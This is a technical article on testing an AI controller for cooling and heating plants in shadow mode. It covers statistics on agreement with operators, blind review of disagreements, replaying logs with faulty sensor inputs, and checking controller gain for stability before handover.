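Removing the previous setpoint from the AI's inputs may not stop the AI from copying it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found this kind of copying in programs that learn from a history of observations, and in a cooling plant such a history reveals the setpoint. If the water has stayed near 7 °C all morning, the setpoint is almost certainly 7 °C.

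### How much evidence a day contains

If the gap is 1 °C at 15:00, it will probably be close to 1 °C at 15:05, so the second sample adds little. Let *r* be the correlation between the gap in one sample and the gap in the next. If the correlation fades steadily with distance, as *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on, the variance of the average gap is larger than for independent samples by a factor of

*1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) / (1 − r)*

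The number of independent samples that would carry the same information is therefore

*n′ = n(1 − r) / (1 + r)*

With *r* = 0.95, the factor is 39, so the day's 288 samples are equivalent to about seven independent ones, or one every three and a quarter hours. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the standard error of the day's average is about 0.18 °C. Treating the samples as independent would give 0.03 °C.

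Even seven may be too many, because the formula comes from the standard method for estimating uncertainty in energy savings, which was designed for daily data. SBW Consulting's *Uncertainty Approaches and Analyses for Regression Models and ECAM* (2017) warns against trusting it for hourly data, where a value may correlate with values from several hours, a day or even a week earlier. Five-minute data have the same problem. *Evaluation of methods to assess the uncertainty in estimated energy savings*, which used data from 69 commercial buildings, found that standard methods tend to underestimate the uncertainty, more so with hourly models than with daily ones. The error can also go the other way, as in SBW Consulting's tests on daily data, where the correction seemed to exaggerate the effect of correlation.

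A block bootstrap makes weaker assumptions. Engineers split the trial into blocks of a day or a week, draw blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until they have a trial of the original length, and recalculate the median gap. They repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the medians as the range. Ali and colleagues use seven-day blocks for their estimates of total energy use. A four-week trial contains only four separate weeks, so its range will be rough whatever the method.

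Adding units helps less than it would if they were independent. The hotel's 104 units share the same weather and the same agent, so a hot week affects all of them at once.

### How far operators differ from one another

If operators choose different setpoints under the same conditions, an AI can't match all of them. In *The Guy at the Controls*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2009) combined hourly fuel data from five US power plants with records of who was on shift. They compared operators after allowing for output, changes in output, outdoor temperature, recent start-ups and the type of shift.

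At a large coal plant, the best operator used over 3% less fuel per unit of electricity than the worst. Bushnell and Wolfram estimate that the plant would save about $3.5 million a year if every operator matched the best. At a gas plant, the gap between best and worst was 1.9%. They found no clear difference at three other plants, which all had the same owner. Those plants' records identified only four shift teams, not individuals, which would make any difference harder to detect. Staff at one of the three also used an in-house program to instruct operators on the best settings, which may have made their choices more alike.

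These figures describe fuel use, which depends on many settings at once. Pietila and Haavisto (2010), in *Comparison of operator performance in a mineral processing plant*, instead grouped the plant's process data by the operator on duty and found statistically significant differences in most of the variables. Their test ranks all the values together and checks whether some operators' values tend to rank higher. It assumes independent samples, so correlated plant data can make such differences look more certain than they are. Bushnell and Wolfram allowed for correlation within each day.

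Engineers can measure this spread for the plant in the trial by sorting the records by load, outdoor temperature and available equipment, then calculating the median difference between each pair of operators' setpoints under similar conditions. If two operators typically differ by 0.6 °C and the AI differs from each by 0.5 °C, the AI's setpoints are no more unusual than an operator's. The same 0.5 °C gap needs an explanation if all the operators stay within 0.1 °C of each other.

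This works only if the log identifies the operator, and often it doesn't. At Bushnell and Wolfram's coal plant, nobody had signed the log for 24% of the hours when the plant was producing power. Setpoints also carry over between shifts. An operator who arrives at seven in the morning may leave the night shift's setpoint alone for hours, so the value at 7:05 is hardly that operator's choice. Counting only setpoints that the operator changed or confirmed avoids this problem but leaves less data.

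### Why a good operator and a good AI may disagree

Operators keep safety margins, some of them wider than necessary, and an AI that searches for savings will tend to use up those margins. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes an early deployment at a polymer manufacturer in which the AI's setpoints went beyond the range operators were comfortable with, and the existing PID control took over. At one of the company's facilities, operators rejected 23% of the AI's 15 policies over six months. Since 23% of 15 isn't a whole number, they probably rejected three or four. Neither the PID takeover nor the rejections show whether the operators were too cautious or the AI's choices too risky.

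Operators also know things that no sensor measures. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which studies how AI agents obtain information from people, describes an operator as someone who "knows today's facts without looking them up". An operator may know that a pump is due for repair at two o'clock, or that a conference will fill the building at four. Some of this knowledge is permanent but unwritten, such as which instruments to trust. The operating rules at the Korean dry-air plant give dew-point sensors priority over relative humidity sensors, which are unreliable below about 5% relative humidity. Joo and Kim report that the plant mostly operates in that range. An AI that relied on the humidity readings could make proposals that looked reasonable to anyone who trusted the same sensors.

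Setpoints sometimes differ because the AI and the operators have different aims. Bushnell and Wolfram note that fuel efficiency and low emissions often conflict in a power plant. An operator who gives up some efficiency to stay below an emissions limit will choose different setpoints from an AI that minimises fuel use, even if each achieves its aim perfectly.

Operators also make mistakes or lose interest. Coal boilers need regular jets of steam to clear soot from their tubes, ideally in a sequence that suits the boiler's current state. Managers told Bushnell and Wolfram about one operator who would "trigger all the blowers at once and go have a sandwich". If an AI proposed a careful sequence, it would differ from what this operator did, and it would be the better choice.

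A well-tuned rule is therefore a useful third set of setpoints to include in the comparison. Zhao and colleagues included one in a simulation of the water that carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The AI learned to keep this water about 4 °C above the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach, and to start a second chiller at about 720 kW. Engineers already use essentially the same rule, and the AI's advantage over a tuned version was only 1.3%. In a plant like this, an AI has little to gain by departing far from the rule, so a large departure is more likely to be a mistake. If the AI and the rule agree but the operators differ, the operators' choice is the one to examine first.

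### Judging disagreements blind

For the larger gaps, people have to decide case by case who was right. If reviewers can see which setpoint came from the AI, their opinion of AI will affect the verdict, and if they can see each other's verdicts, they may copy the first one. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) estimates the effect of this copying with a mathematical model of one proposer and three reviewers, each of whom is right 90% of the time when judging alone. Strong copying raises the share of cases in which all three approve a wrong proposal from 10.1% to 59.6%, and it raises the majority's overall error rate from 3.5% to 9.6%. Blind voting, in which reviewers can't see each other's verdicts, keeps the overall error rate at 3.5%. These numbers follow from an assumed rule for copying and don't measure real reviewers, but blind voting takes very little effort.

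A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Engineers join consecutive samples into episodes, so that a three-hour disagreement counts once and not 36 times. They select every episode above a threshold, such as 1 °C for an hour, and a random sample of periods in which the AI and operators agreed, since both may have been wrong.
2. For each episode, they prepare a sheet with the readings the AI had at the time. It leaves out everything that happened afterwards, because the later readings show only the effect of the operator's choice.
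3. At least two experienced operators, neither of them on duty at the time, each write down the range of setpoints they would accept.
4. The reviewers then see the two setpoints, labelled A and B in random order, and judge each one acceptable or not.
5. They receive the shift log, work orders and event calendar, and judge again.
6. An engineer who did not build the AI assigns a category from the written answers.

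The blinding will be imperfect. If the water has been at 7 °C since morning, reviewers can guess that 7 °C is the executed setpoint. Having them write down a range of setpoints first reduces the harm. Reviewers can also record their guesses at the end about which setpoint was the AI's, and the report should say so if they are right much more than half the time. Blinding can't correct a mistaken belief that everyone at the plant shares, so it is worth including one reviewer from another site.

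The categories follow from the two rounds of judgement.

| Category | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI error | Reviewers reject the AI's setpoint on the information it had | 8 °C at a load that needs 5.6 °C |
| Operator error | Reviewers reject the executed setpoint even with the shift log and work orders | 5.6 °C left over from a hot afternoon and still in force at 3 a.m. |
| Missing information | Reviewers accept the AI's setpoint at first and reject it after reading the shift log and work orders | A pump is under repair |
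| Different aims | Reviewers accept both setpoints as ways to reach different goals | The AI saves power while the operator keeps a reserve for the conference |
| Undecidable | The evidence is missing or contradictory, or the reviewers still disagree | The flow meter failed |

An episode can be both an AI error and an operator error. Reviewers should also record the fact that decided the case, such as the pump repair. *From Questions to Decisions* notes that a rejection containing the relevant fact lets an AI agent correct its plan without asking. In a shadow run nobody sends the AI rejections, but engineers can use the recorded fact to see which input to add.

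Three of these categories resemble a list in Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*. Their example is an agent in shadow mode at an invented factory, where real operation reveals things its designers left out, such as temporary maintenance, shift changes and human overrides. Wang and colleagues separate cases where the agent broke a constraint that the test represented correctly, cases where the test's model of the factory omitted or misrepresented a real constraint, and cases where the evidence is too ambiguous for a verdict. They warn that counting every mismatch as the agent's error biases the test in favour of its own assumptions. Their list omits operator error and different aims because they compare the agent with reality, not with another decision-maker.

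A disagreement caused by missing information still counts against the AI, because it would have sent the wrong setpoint had it been in control. Retraining on the same data won't help, so the usual remedy is to add an input or a rule that hands control to the operator during maintenance. If the AI and the operators disagree because they have different aims, the plant's managers need to resolve it, and they may find that nobody told the AI's designers about the conference reserve.

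Undecidable cases should stay in the total, because dropping them makes the AI's error rate look more precise than it is. If reviewers examine 60 large disagreements and find 10 AI errors and 15 undecidable cases, the AI was wrong in between 17% and 42% of the disagreements, depending on how many of the undecidable cases were also AI errors. Dropping those 15 would give a single figure of 22%. Even if 60 independent cases contain no AI errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%.

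### Why an imitator's agreement does not make it safe

Some controllers are trained to imitate operators' records, so high agreement with the operators shows that the training worked on the situations in those records. These controllers also copy the operators' mistakes and unnecessary margins, which comparison with the same operators can't reveal. Zhou and colleagues add that such controllers often fit the most common situations too closely and perform poorly in rare ones.

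A more serious problem appears when the imitator takes control, because its own small errors then change the conditions it has to respond to. Suppose the air temperature in a building drifts slightly from its target. Without correction, 80% of any deviation remains after five minutes, and with the operators' corrections, 50% remains. The deviations in the records are about 0.01 °C, too small for an imitator to learn the correction properly. It learns one with the wrong sign, so each deviation grows to 120% of its previous size every five minutes. On the operators' data, its corrections differ from theirs by 0.007 °C, which no measure of agreement would pick up. When the imitator is in control, a deviation of 0.01 °C grows to about 0.8 °C in two hours.

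Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator that behaves smoothly and predictably can make errors in control that are exponentially larger, as the run gets longer, than its errors on the expert's data. This holds even in about the easiest conditions for imitation, where disturbances die out quickly by themselves and the expert also behaves smoothly and predictably. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's records, including offline reinforcement learning.

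It has exceptions. An imitator may escape if its policy is more complicated, for example if it uses past states or randomizes its actions in ways that depend on the situation. It may also escape if the expert's records cover a wide enough spread of situations. A record of one constant setpoint has very little spread, and high agreement is easiest to achieve on that kind of record.

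## What the trial shows about behaviour during disturbances

A four-week trial with a sample every five minutes has 8,064 rows. If a chiller trips once and the plant takes half an hour to recover, only six of those rows cover the disturbance. The AI could propose absurd setpoints in all six, and the median gap between its setpoints and the operators' would hardly change. Averages over calm weeks are therefore weak evidence of dynamic robustness, which is a controller's ability to keep the plant stable and within limits through disturbances, delays, faulty readings and changes of operating state.

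A longer trial helps only if the extra weeks include disturbances. Zhang and colleagues argue that the evidence for giving an AI agent more autonomy has to come from rare operating conditions, not from accumulated running hours. They limit this argument to language-model agents and exempt controllers with fixed weights, because these stay the same throughout. The argument applies to fixed controllers too, because a month of mild weather doesn't show what a controller does when a chiller trips, even if its weights never change.

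Engineers can learn more from the same log by dividing it into events and scoring each one. The scores cover only the AI's proposals, and a controller that makes steady proposals in shadow mode could still be unstable once connected.

### Cutting the record into events

An event is the stretch of log around one disturbance. For a cooling plant, the list might look like this.

| Event | How to find it in the records | What may go wrong in the proposals |
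|---|---|---|
| Load ramp | Cooling load changes by more than 20% in half an hour | The AI moves late or overshoots |
| Equipment trip | A chiller or pump stops without a command | The remaining machines can't reach the proposed setpoint |
| Faulty sensor | A reading freezes, jumps or departs from a second sensor | The proposal follows the bad reading |
| Lost communication | Rows are missing or time stamps are old | The proposal freezes, then jumps when data return |
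| Change of operating mode | The plant starts up or switches to night operation | The AI alternates between two setpoints |
| Shift change | Staff rota | The gap changes although the AI's proposals don't |

Engineers should identify disturbances without looking at the AI's proposals. If they start from the largest gaps between the AI's setpoints and the operators', they will miss disturbances in which both responded late. The period analysed for each disturbance can begin half an hour before it and end once the readings have been steady for half an hour. The analysis should also include some quiet periods of the same length, because an AI that reverses its setpoint changes three times during a load ramp may do the same when nothing is happening.

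Some sensor faults don't show up in the sensor's own readings. If the water temperature sensor reads half a degree too high, the fast loop cools the water until the sensor shows 7 °C, and the log shows no error even though the water is at 6.5 °C. Only a second sensor or a calibration record will reveal the error.

Lost communication can also make the record of executed setpoints wrong. In the real building described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), the controller chose an action every 30 minutes, so a disconnected relay could leave a valve in its old position until the next action. The same fault can affect an operator's setpoint during an open-loop trial, so that the log shows 6.5 °C while the chiller still uses 7 °C. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a month-long trial of home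 heating, recommends removing such mismatched rows from a controller's training data. The analysis of events should keep these rows and label them, because the AI will face the same faults once it is in control.

An open-loop trial has an advantage over successive live tests because the AI and the operator meet each disturbance from the same starting point. In the live runs reported in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), the team controlled the production mode and the heat demand, but the plant began each run in a different state, which made the results hard to compare. The open-loop advantage lasts only until the operator's first move, after which the AI is reading data from a plant that the operator has changed. Separate trips may also start from different plant states, so a report should show each event separately before averaging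 the results.

### Four measures for each event

Let *p*(*t*) be the proposed setpoint at step *t*. The safety envelope is the set of fixed limits on the value and rate of change of setpoints. A program outside the AI enforces these limits.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Delay | Time from the start of the event to the first move of a chosen minimum size in the right direction |
| Travel | Sum of \|*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − 1)\| over the event |
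| Reversals | Number of moves whose direction is opposite to that of the previous move |
| Clipping | Share of samples in which the safety envelope changes the AI's raw output |

Process plants already use travel and reversals to look for wear. ABB's software for monitoring control loops calculates both per hour for each valve. According to its manual, *Section 8 Control Loop Asset Monitor (CLAM)*, high travel means the controller is aggressively tuned, and frequent reversals might cause excessive mechanical wear. Every setpoint reversal makes the chillers work harder and then back off, or the other way round.

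A controller can score well on energy and still make a lot of these movements. *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy* (2026) simulated a controller for cattle barns and counted its command changes, sudden changes and reversals. The controller scored 92.6% on the study's own energy measure, but the study recommended stronger penalties on switching or limits on the rate of change because of the counts. Another way to limit small movements is to give the AI fewer choices. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, the AI could only switch each machine off or run it at one of two fixed setpoints. This was meant to steady the real plant, but it left less room for savings. For such a controller, the number of switches is a more useful measure than travel.

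Operators' setpoints will nearly always travel less than the AI's, because operators make a few changes a day while the AI recalculates every few minutes. It is fairer to compare the AI's travel during a disturbance with its own travel in quiet periods, or with that of a well-tuned rule. Delay should also be read alongside the number of reversals, because an AI that moves constantly will soon make a move in the right direction by chance.

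In shadow mode, a rate limit measured from the executed setpoint, like the hotel's, clips the AI's requests more than it would if the AI were in control, because the executed setpoint doesn't follow those requests. Engineers should therefore count rate-limit clipping separately from clipping by the fixed minimum and maximum, which doesn't depend on who is in control.

### A load ramp, worked through

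Suppose the cooling load starts to rise at 14:00. The AI calculates a setpoint every ten minutes, and the operator lowers the executed setpoint at 14:12 and again at 14:32.

| Time | Executed setpoint (°C) | Proposed setpoint (°C) | Gap (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 14:10 | 7.0 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| 14:20 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 14:30 | 6.5 | 5.8 | −0.7 |
| 14:40 | 6.0 | 6.1 | +0.1 |

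The two setpoints end only 0.1 °C apart, and the median size of the gap between them is also 0.1 °C. But the operator's setpoint moves a total of 1.0 °C (0.5 + 0.5) and never reverses, while the AI's moves 3.5 °C (1.5 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) and reverses three times. The AI first changes its setpoint ten minutes after the ramp begins and the operator after twelve, but this difference is too small to matter because the AI acts only every ten minutes.

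An envelope limiting changes to 1 °C from the executed setpoint would have altered only one of the five proposals, raising it from 5.5 °C to 6.0 °C. Travel would have fallen to 2.5 °C, but all three reversals would have remained, since a rate limit can make an oscillation smaller without removing it.

Some of the reversals may be responses to the operator. At 14:10 the AI proposed much colder water. Two minutes later the operator lowered the setpoint part of the way, so by 14:20 less extra cooling was needed, and the AI raised its proposal to 6.5 °C. Its rise at 14:40 also came just after the operator made a change. If the AI had been in control, the water would have been cooling towards 5.5 °C by 14:20, and we can't tell from the log what the AI would have proposed then. The drop to 5.8 °C at 14:30 is harder to explain this way, because the operator had not changed the setpoint since 14:12.

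Engineers can separate these causes to some extent. They can count reversals that follow an operator's move within two steps separately from the rest. They can also recalculate the AI's proposals with the executed setpoint in its inputs held at 7.0 °C. If a reversal disappears, the AI was responding to that input. If it remains, the AI may still have been responding to the colder water, because this test leaves its other readings unchanged.

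Long periods with a constant executed setpoint give the clearest evidence. *Loop Performance Diagnostics*, another part of ABB's manual, notes that when a controller is in manual mode, any significant oscillation must come from outside it. Likewise, an AI whose output isn't connected can't cause an oscillation in the plant's readings. If the readings and the AI's proposals oscillate together, the AI is following something in the plant. If the proposals oscillate while the readings are steady, the cause is inside the AI or in how the software feeds its past outputs back to it.

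### Replaying events with faulty inputs

A month of live data may contain one sensor fault, or none. Engineers can create more by replaying logged events through the frozen controller with deliberate errors in its inputs:

1. They first replay the event without any error. The new proposals should match the log, and if they don't, the log is missing something that the controller used.
2. They start the replay early enough to fill the controller's memory. The hotel's agent takes in its last twenty steps, so its replay needs a lead of at least 100 minutes.
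3. They alter one input by adding noise or a constant offset, delaying it, freezing it at one value or removing it.
4. They compare the altered proposals with the original ones and divide the change by the error:

*sensitivity = (altered proposal − original proposal) / sensor error*

For example, suppose the AI proposes a water temperature of 6.1 °C, and raising the outdoor temperature reading by 1 °C lowers the proposal to 5.9 °C, a sensitivity of −0.2 °C per degree. A normal sensor error of half a degree then changes the proposal by only 0.1 °C. But if the sensor sticks at 24 °C in the morning and the afternoon reaches 33 °C, the reading is 9 °C too low. At the same sensitivity, the proposed water temperature would be 1.8 °C too high at the hottest time of day.

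The controller's response may jump as sensor error grows, so one sensitivity figure isn't enough. An error of 0.2 °C might change nothing while 0.3 °C starts a second chiller. Engineers should test errors of several sizes in both directions and report the smallest one that causes a jump. To measure sensitivity to noise, they can repeat the replay a hundred times with different random values and divide the spread of the proposals by the spread of the noise. They should also count travel and reversals again, since noise can make an otherwise smooth controller change its proposals often. Larsson and Hägglund design PID controllers under a limit on the control activity caused by measurement noise, because large changes from one sample to the next may harm actuators.

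A controller's time step determines which delays are worth testing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, some delays were negligible because the controller acted only every half hour, but a lost relay connection could make it miss a whole step. A replay for such a controller should therefore include a missed step as well as a reading that arrives a few seconds late.

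A replay can also measure recovery, by counting the steps from the end of the fault until the altered proposals match the original ones again. Ali and colleagues report something similar for their hotel forecaster, which predicts temperatures but doesn't yet influence the valves. They replay historical data through the same code that handles live requests. In three cases, a reading jumped by 3.3 to 5.1 °C for a single cycle, and the forecasts settled after one, five and nine cycles. The five-cycle case came from a noisy period in which the next forecast was wrong by 6.5 °C. In the other two cases, the error was below 0.5 °C.

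A changed proposal doesn't always lead to a worse result. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) measured decisions and their results separately in a simulation of 20 building zones over 30 days. A simple controller increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. One version used the true level, while another used readings from a sensor with noise, drift and gaps. Their decisions differed 2.6% of the time under normal drift and 7.0% under eight times as much drift, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. Unnecessary and missed increases were about equally common and partly cancelled out, and the air changed too slowly for 15 minutes of wrong ventilation to matter much.

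Filtering noisy readings can increase disagreement. In the same simulation, when Saad Saoud's controller used the median of the last three readings, disagreement under normal drift rose from 2.6% to 6.3%, because the filter reacted late whenever carbon dioxide crossed the threshold. Engineers who add a filter after a bad replay should run the replay again and check the filter's delay.

The reassuring result may not carry over to a chiller plant. The simulated drift went in both directions, and Saad Saoud thinks a constant bias could do more damage by repeatedly pushing readings across the threshold. A wrong decision could also last longer on machines with minimum running times. Replay shows how much a faulty sensor changes the AI's decisions, but estimating the physical effect requires a plant model.

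### Measuring robustness and resilience on a simulated grid

The EU's AI Act requires AI in high-risk uses to be robust but doesn't set out in detail how to measure robustness. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose measures for an AI that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how lines connect at substations. They define robustness as the ability to maintain performance when something disturbs the AI's inputs, and resilience as the ability to adapt and recover quickly afterwards.

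Their robustness measures compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one:

- the loss of total reward
- the number of steps before the grid fails
- the reward earned per action, which falls if the AI takes many unnecessary actions
- the number of decisions that change
- the similarity of each changed decision to the original, from 0 to 1, based on how many of the same connections and substations it affects
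- for each input, the share of disturbances to it that coincide with a changed decision, which identifies weak spots

Resilience is measured by the area between the two reward curves, the time from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and the time from there to the highest reward that follows. The similarity between the states of the disturbed and undisturbed grids is also tracked.

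Tjhay and colleagues tested an existing AI on a simulated grid with 14 nodes and averaged the results across 35 runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps. Three programs altered the AI's input readings but not the grid. The first imitated ordinary faults by setting a random reading to zero or scaling it by a random factor, with each fault lasting half an hour on average. The second changed all the readings at every step by up to 10%, choosing the changes that made the AI's best action look least attractive. The third used reinforcement learning to find the most damaging moments to interfere, and could replace up to three readings with zero or a huge number.

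| Result | Random faults, 20% chance per step | Random faults at every step | Small targeted changes | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of changed decisions | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Steps to lowest reward | 479 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Steps from lowest to highest reward | 527 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Area between reward curves per 1,000 steps | 47 | 78 | 10 | 109 |

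Under random faults, the AI's total reward and survival time stayed above 90% of normal unless a new fault occurred at every step, although it took more actions. The small targeted changes did little harm. Under the learned attack, reward, survival time and reward per action all fell below 30% of normal. Part of that difference arises because the learned attack could set a reading to zero, which is a much larger error than 10%.

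The number of changed decisions rose steadily with the frequency of random faults, but it is a poor guide to the damage. Random faults with an 80% chance per step changed 27 decisions per 1,000 steps and left reward and survival above 90%. The learned attack changed twice as many and ruined the run because its disturbances were deliberately timed. A replay of a cooling plant's log should therefore place sensor faults both at random and at the worst times, such as the peak of a load ramp.

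The resilience measures are less convincing. The time to the lowest reward was between 424 and 480 steps, or 35 to 40 hours, under every kind of disturbance, so it hardly distinguished mild disturbances from disastrous ones. The area between the curves showed no clear trend as random faults became more frequent, going from 47 to 146, 55, 111 and 78. Tjhay and colleagues also leave the pass marks for all these measures to future work.

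In an open-loop trial, engineers can count changed decisions, score their similarity and find weak inputs by replay. They cannot measure loss of reward, survival time or grid recovery, because these depend on the AI's actions taking effect, as they did in the simulation.

### What the hotel trial found on live data

The first live results from the hotel are overall figures with no breakdown by event, so they can hide how the agent behaved during particular events. Valve commands tended to rise with room temperature (the correlation of +0.55), but that figure does not show the on-off switching on the fan-coil units, the small room units absent from the agent's training.

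If room temperatures are normally distributed, a crude thermostat that opens a valve fully above the average temperature and closes it below would produce a correlation of about 0.8 between valve position and temperature. A correlation of 0.55 therefore can't rule out a controller that keeps opening and closing the valves. Fan-coil units also make up most of the units in the trial. The hotel has only 13 larger air-handling units, so at least 91 of the 104 must be fan-coil units.

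The 10-point limit on valve moves would soften the switching in closed loop, because a valve would need at least 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open. By then, the room may have changed enough for the agent to reverse the valve. Ali and colleagues report that the limit rarely took effect and give a mean of 5.6 points, which appears to be the average size of the moves. This is surprising for an agent that switches between extremes. Perhaps the existing loop had often already moved the valve close to the same extreme, or averaging over all units hid large moves on some of them. Reporting how often the limit took effect for each class of unit would help to settle this.

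The historical file omits fan-off periods, which make up 23% of the fan-coil units' live cycles. With the fan off, little air passes over the coil, so the valve has much less effect on the room. The agent's inputs cover its last twenty states, actions and rewards, so data from a fan-off period remain in them for up to 100 minutes after the fan restarts. The trial should score fan-off periods and restarts as separate events, and the agent needs the fan's status as an input.

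Energy use is one of the agent's inputs, so the broken energy meter was in effect an unplanned sensor test. The live results so far come from an agent running without that reading, and its proposals may change once the meter works again. Engineers could estimate the change beforehand by replaying older data with and without the energy reading.

### How much shadow mode adds to earlier tests

The hotel's findings show that shadow mode can catch faults that earlier tests missed, but not how often it does. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) give a figure in *Governed Capability Evolution*, where they tested new versions of a robot's skills first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then in shadow mode beside the version in control. They found 60% of the detected regressions (ways a new version behaved worse) in the sandbox and the other 40% in shadow mode.

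Shadow mode added most to the sandbox tests where timing mattered. In an average run, it revealed eight cases of a skill retrying unstably, which the sandbox never caught. It also revealed 17 cases of drift towards or beyond the robot's operating rules, in addition to the 24 found in the sandbox. The sandbox caught every case of weakened recovery and most of the stalls.

However, the "live" inputs came from a physics simulator rather than a working plant. In it, a robot arm grasped, aligned and placed objects under random disturbances to positions, readings and timing. Qin and colleagues also planted the faults themselves. The 60/40 split therefore depends on which faults they chose and how far the two simulated settings differed, and it leaves out any regression that both stages missed. They acknowledge that the gap between simulation and reality is exactly what shadow mode should catch,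 so the lack of a test on a real robot is a notable weakness.

Their estimate of the consequences of skipping shadow mode has similar limits. Without it, the share of activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour rose from 0% to 6.2%, while task success barely changed. They calculated this from recordings of the full procedure and reran only part of the experiment, with results within two percentage points. This supports the view that measuring task success alone can miss problems that shadow mode finds, but neither figure is a reliable forecast for an energy plant.

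A plant can collect its own figures by recording which stage found each fault and whether an earlier stage could have found it. At the hotel, replaying the historical file could not have revealed that fans were often off, because the file lacked their true status. But the hotel already had many months of records from its fan-coil units, and replaying them through the agent would probably have exposed the on-off switching before the trial began.

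## What cannot be learned until the AI acts

In an open-loop trial, the AI's setpoints don't affect the plant, so even a long trial can't show whether the plant would stay stable under the AI or whether the AI would save energy. Engineers can find out part of this before handover, but they need a measurement of how the plant responds when a setting changes, which the trial doesn't supply.

### An AI that passes every sample and is unstable

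Let *y* be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, in °C, and let *u* be the extra opening of the cooling valve, in percentage points. Suppose the room follows this rule from one five-minute step to the next:

*y(t + 1) = 0.9 y(t) − 0.5 u(t)*

If nobody moves the valve, 90% of any temperature deviation remains after each step, so the room slowly returns to its target. Each extra point of valve opening lowers the temperature at the next step by 0.5 °C. A real valve would have a much weaker effect, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

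Now suppose that whoever is in control opens the valve in proportion to the deviation, so that *u = k y*. The number *k* is the controller's gain. Putting this into the rule gives

*y(t + 1) = (0.9 − 0.5k) y(t)*

The factor in brackets multiplies the deviation at every step. The deviation dies out if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means a gain between −0.2 and 3.8. An operator with a gain of 0.4 has a factor of 0.7 and is stable. An AI with a gain of 4 has a factor of −1.1, so each correction overshoots and leaves a deviation 10% larger in the opposite direction.

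| Step | Deviation under the operator (°C) | Operator's valve move (points) | AI's proposed move (points) | Deviation if the AI were in control (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.280 | −0.110 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.196 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.137 | −0.133 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.146 |

An open-loop trial would record every column except the last. While the operator keeps the room within 0.1 °C of its target, the AI's move and the operator's differ by at most 3.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 points, so the AI passes at every sample if the tolerance is one point. Counting reversals doesn't help either, because the AI's proposals shrink smoothly as the operator removes the deviation. If the AI were in control, it would increase a deviation of 0.1 °C to 1 °C in about 25 steps, or roughly two hours.

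The size of the gap doesn't even put different AIs in the right order.

| AI's gain | Largest gap from the operator (points) | Factor per step | Result in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.07 | 1.05 | The deviation grows steadily |
| 1.8 | 0.14 | 0 | The deviation disappears in one step |
| 3.2 | 0.28 | −0.7 | The deviation alternates and dies out |
| 4 | 0.36 | −1.1 | The deviation alternates and grows |

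The AI that agrees most closely with the operator closes the valve slightly when the room is warm, and it is unstable. The best possible controller differs from the operator by twice as much.

### Checking the gain before handover

The factor depends on the AI's gain and on two numbers that describe the plant. Engineers can measure all three without giving the AI control.

The gain is the slope of the AI's proposed moves against the deviations in the log. Engineers can also find it by replay, as they do for sensitivity to sensor errors. Replay can cover deviations larger than any in the log, which matters because a learned controller may respond more than ten times as strongly to 1 °C as to 0.1 °C.

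A step test gives the plant's two numbers. With the room temperature steady, the operator opens the valve by 0.2 points and leaves it there. The temperature falls by 0.1 °C in the first step, a further 0.09 °C in the second and 0.081 °C in the third. Dividing the first fall by 0.2 gives the valve's effect, 0.5 °C per point. Each fall is 90% of the previous one, which gives the second number, 0.9. MPC projects routinely include tests like this, and they don't involve the AI.

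Real measurements are less exact. If the test shows only that the valve's effect is between 0.4 and 0.6 °C per point, the highest stable gain could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.75, so an AI with a gain of 4 might or might not be stable. A cautious team would take the lower limit, 3.2, and allow the AI perhaps half of it, a gain of about 1.6.

An unnoticed delay can make the result wrong. Suppose commands take one extra step to reach the valve, so that it always responds to the previous reading:

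*y(t + 1) = 0.9 y(t) − 0.5k y(t − 1)*

The highest stable gain then drops from 3.8 to 2. An AI with a gain of 3 passes the simple check comfortably, with a factor of −0.6, but the delay would make its deviations grow by about 22% per step. The delay does not appear in a shadow log, because the AI's commands were never sent to the valve. It is therefore best to send the step test's commands through the same program that will later write the AI's setpoints.

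Most AIs have many inputs, so no single gain describes them. Engineers can still measure an AI's sensitivity to each input around one operating condition and combine these sensitivities with the plant's measured response in a matrix. They then check that the matrix's eigenvalues, which take the place of the factor, are all below 1 in magnitude. They have to repeat this at different loads, and the result holds only for small deviations. A safety envelope limits the damage if the check misses something, but the valve may still swing between the envelope's limits.

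### How small errors lead to unfamiliar conditions

Once the AI in the example has pushed the room 1 °C from its target, the room is ten times further from the target than at any moment in the log. Nobody has compared the AI with an operator in that condition. The AI may not have trained on anything similar, so its next error could be larger, which would push the room even further from the target.

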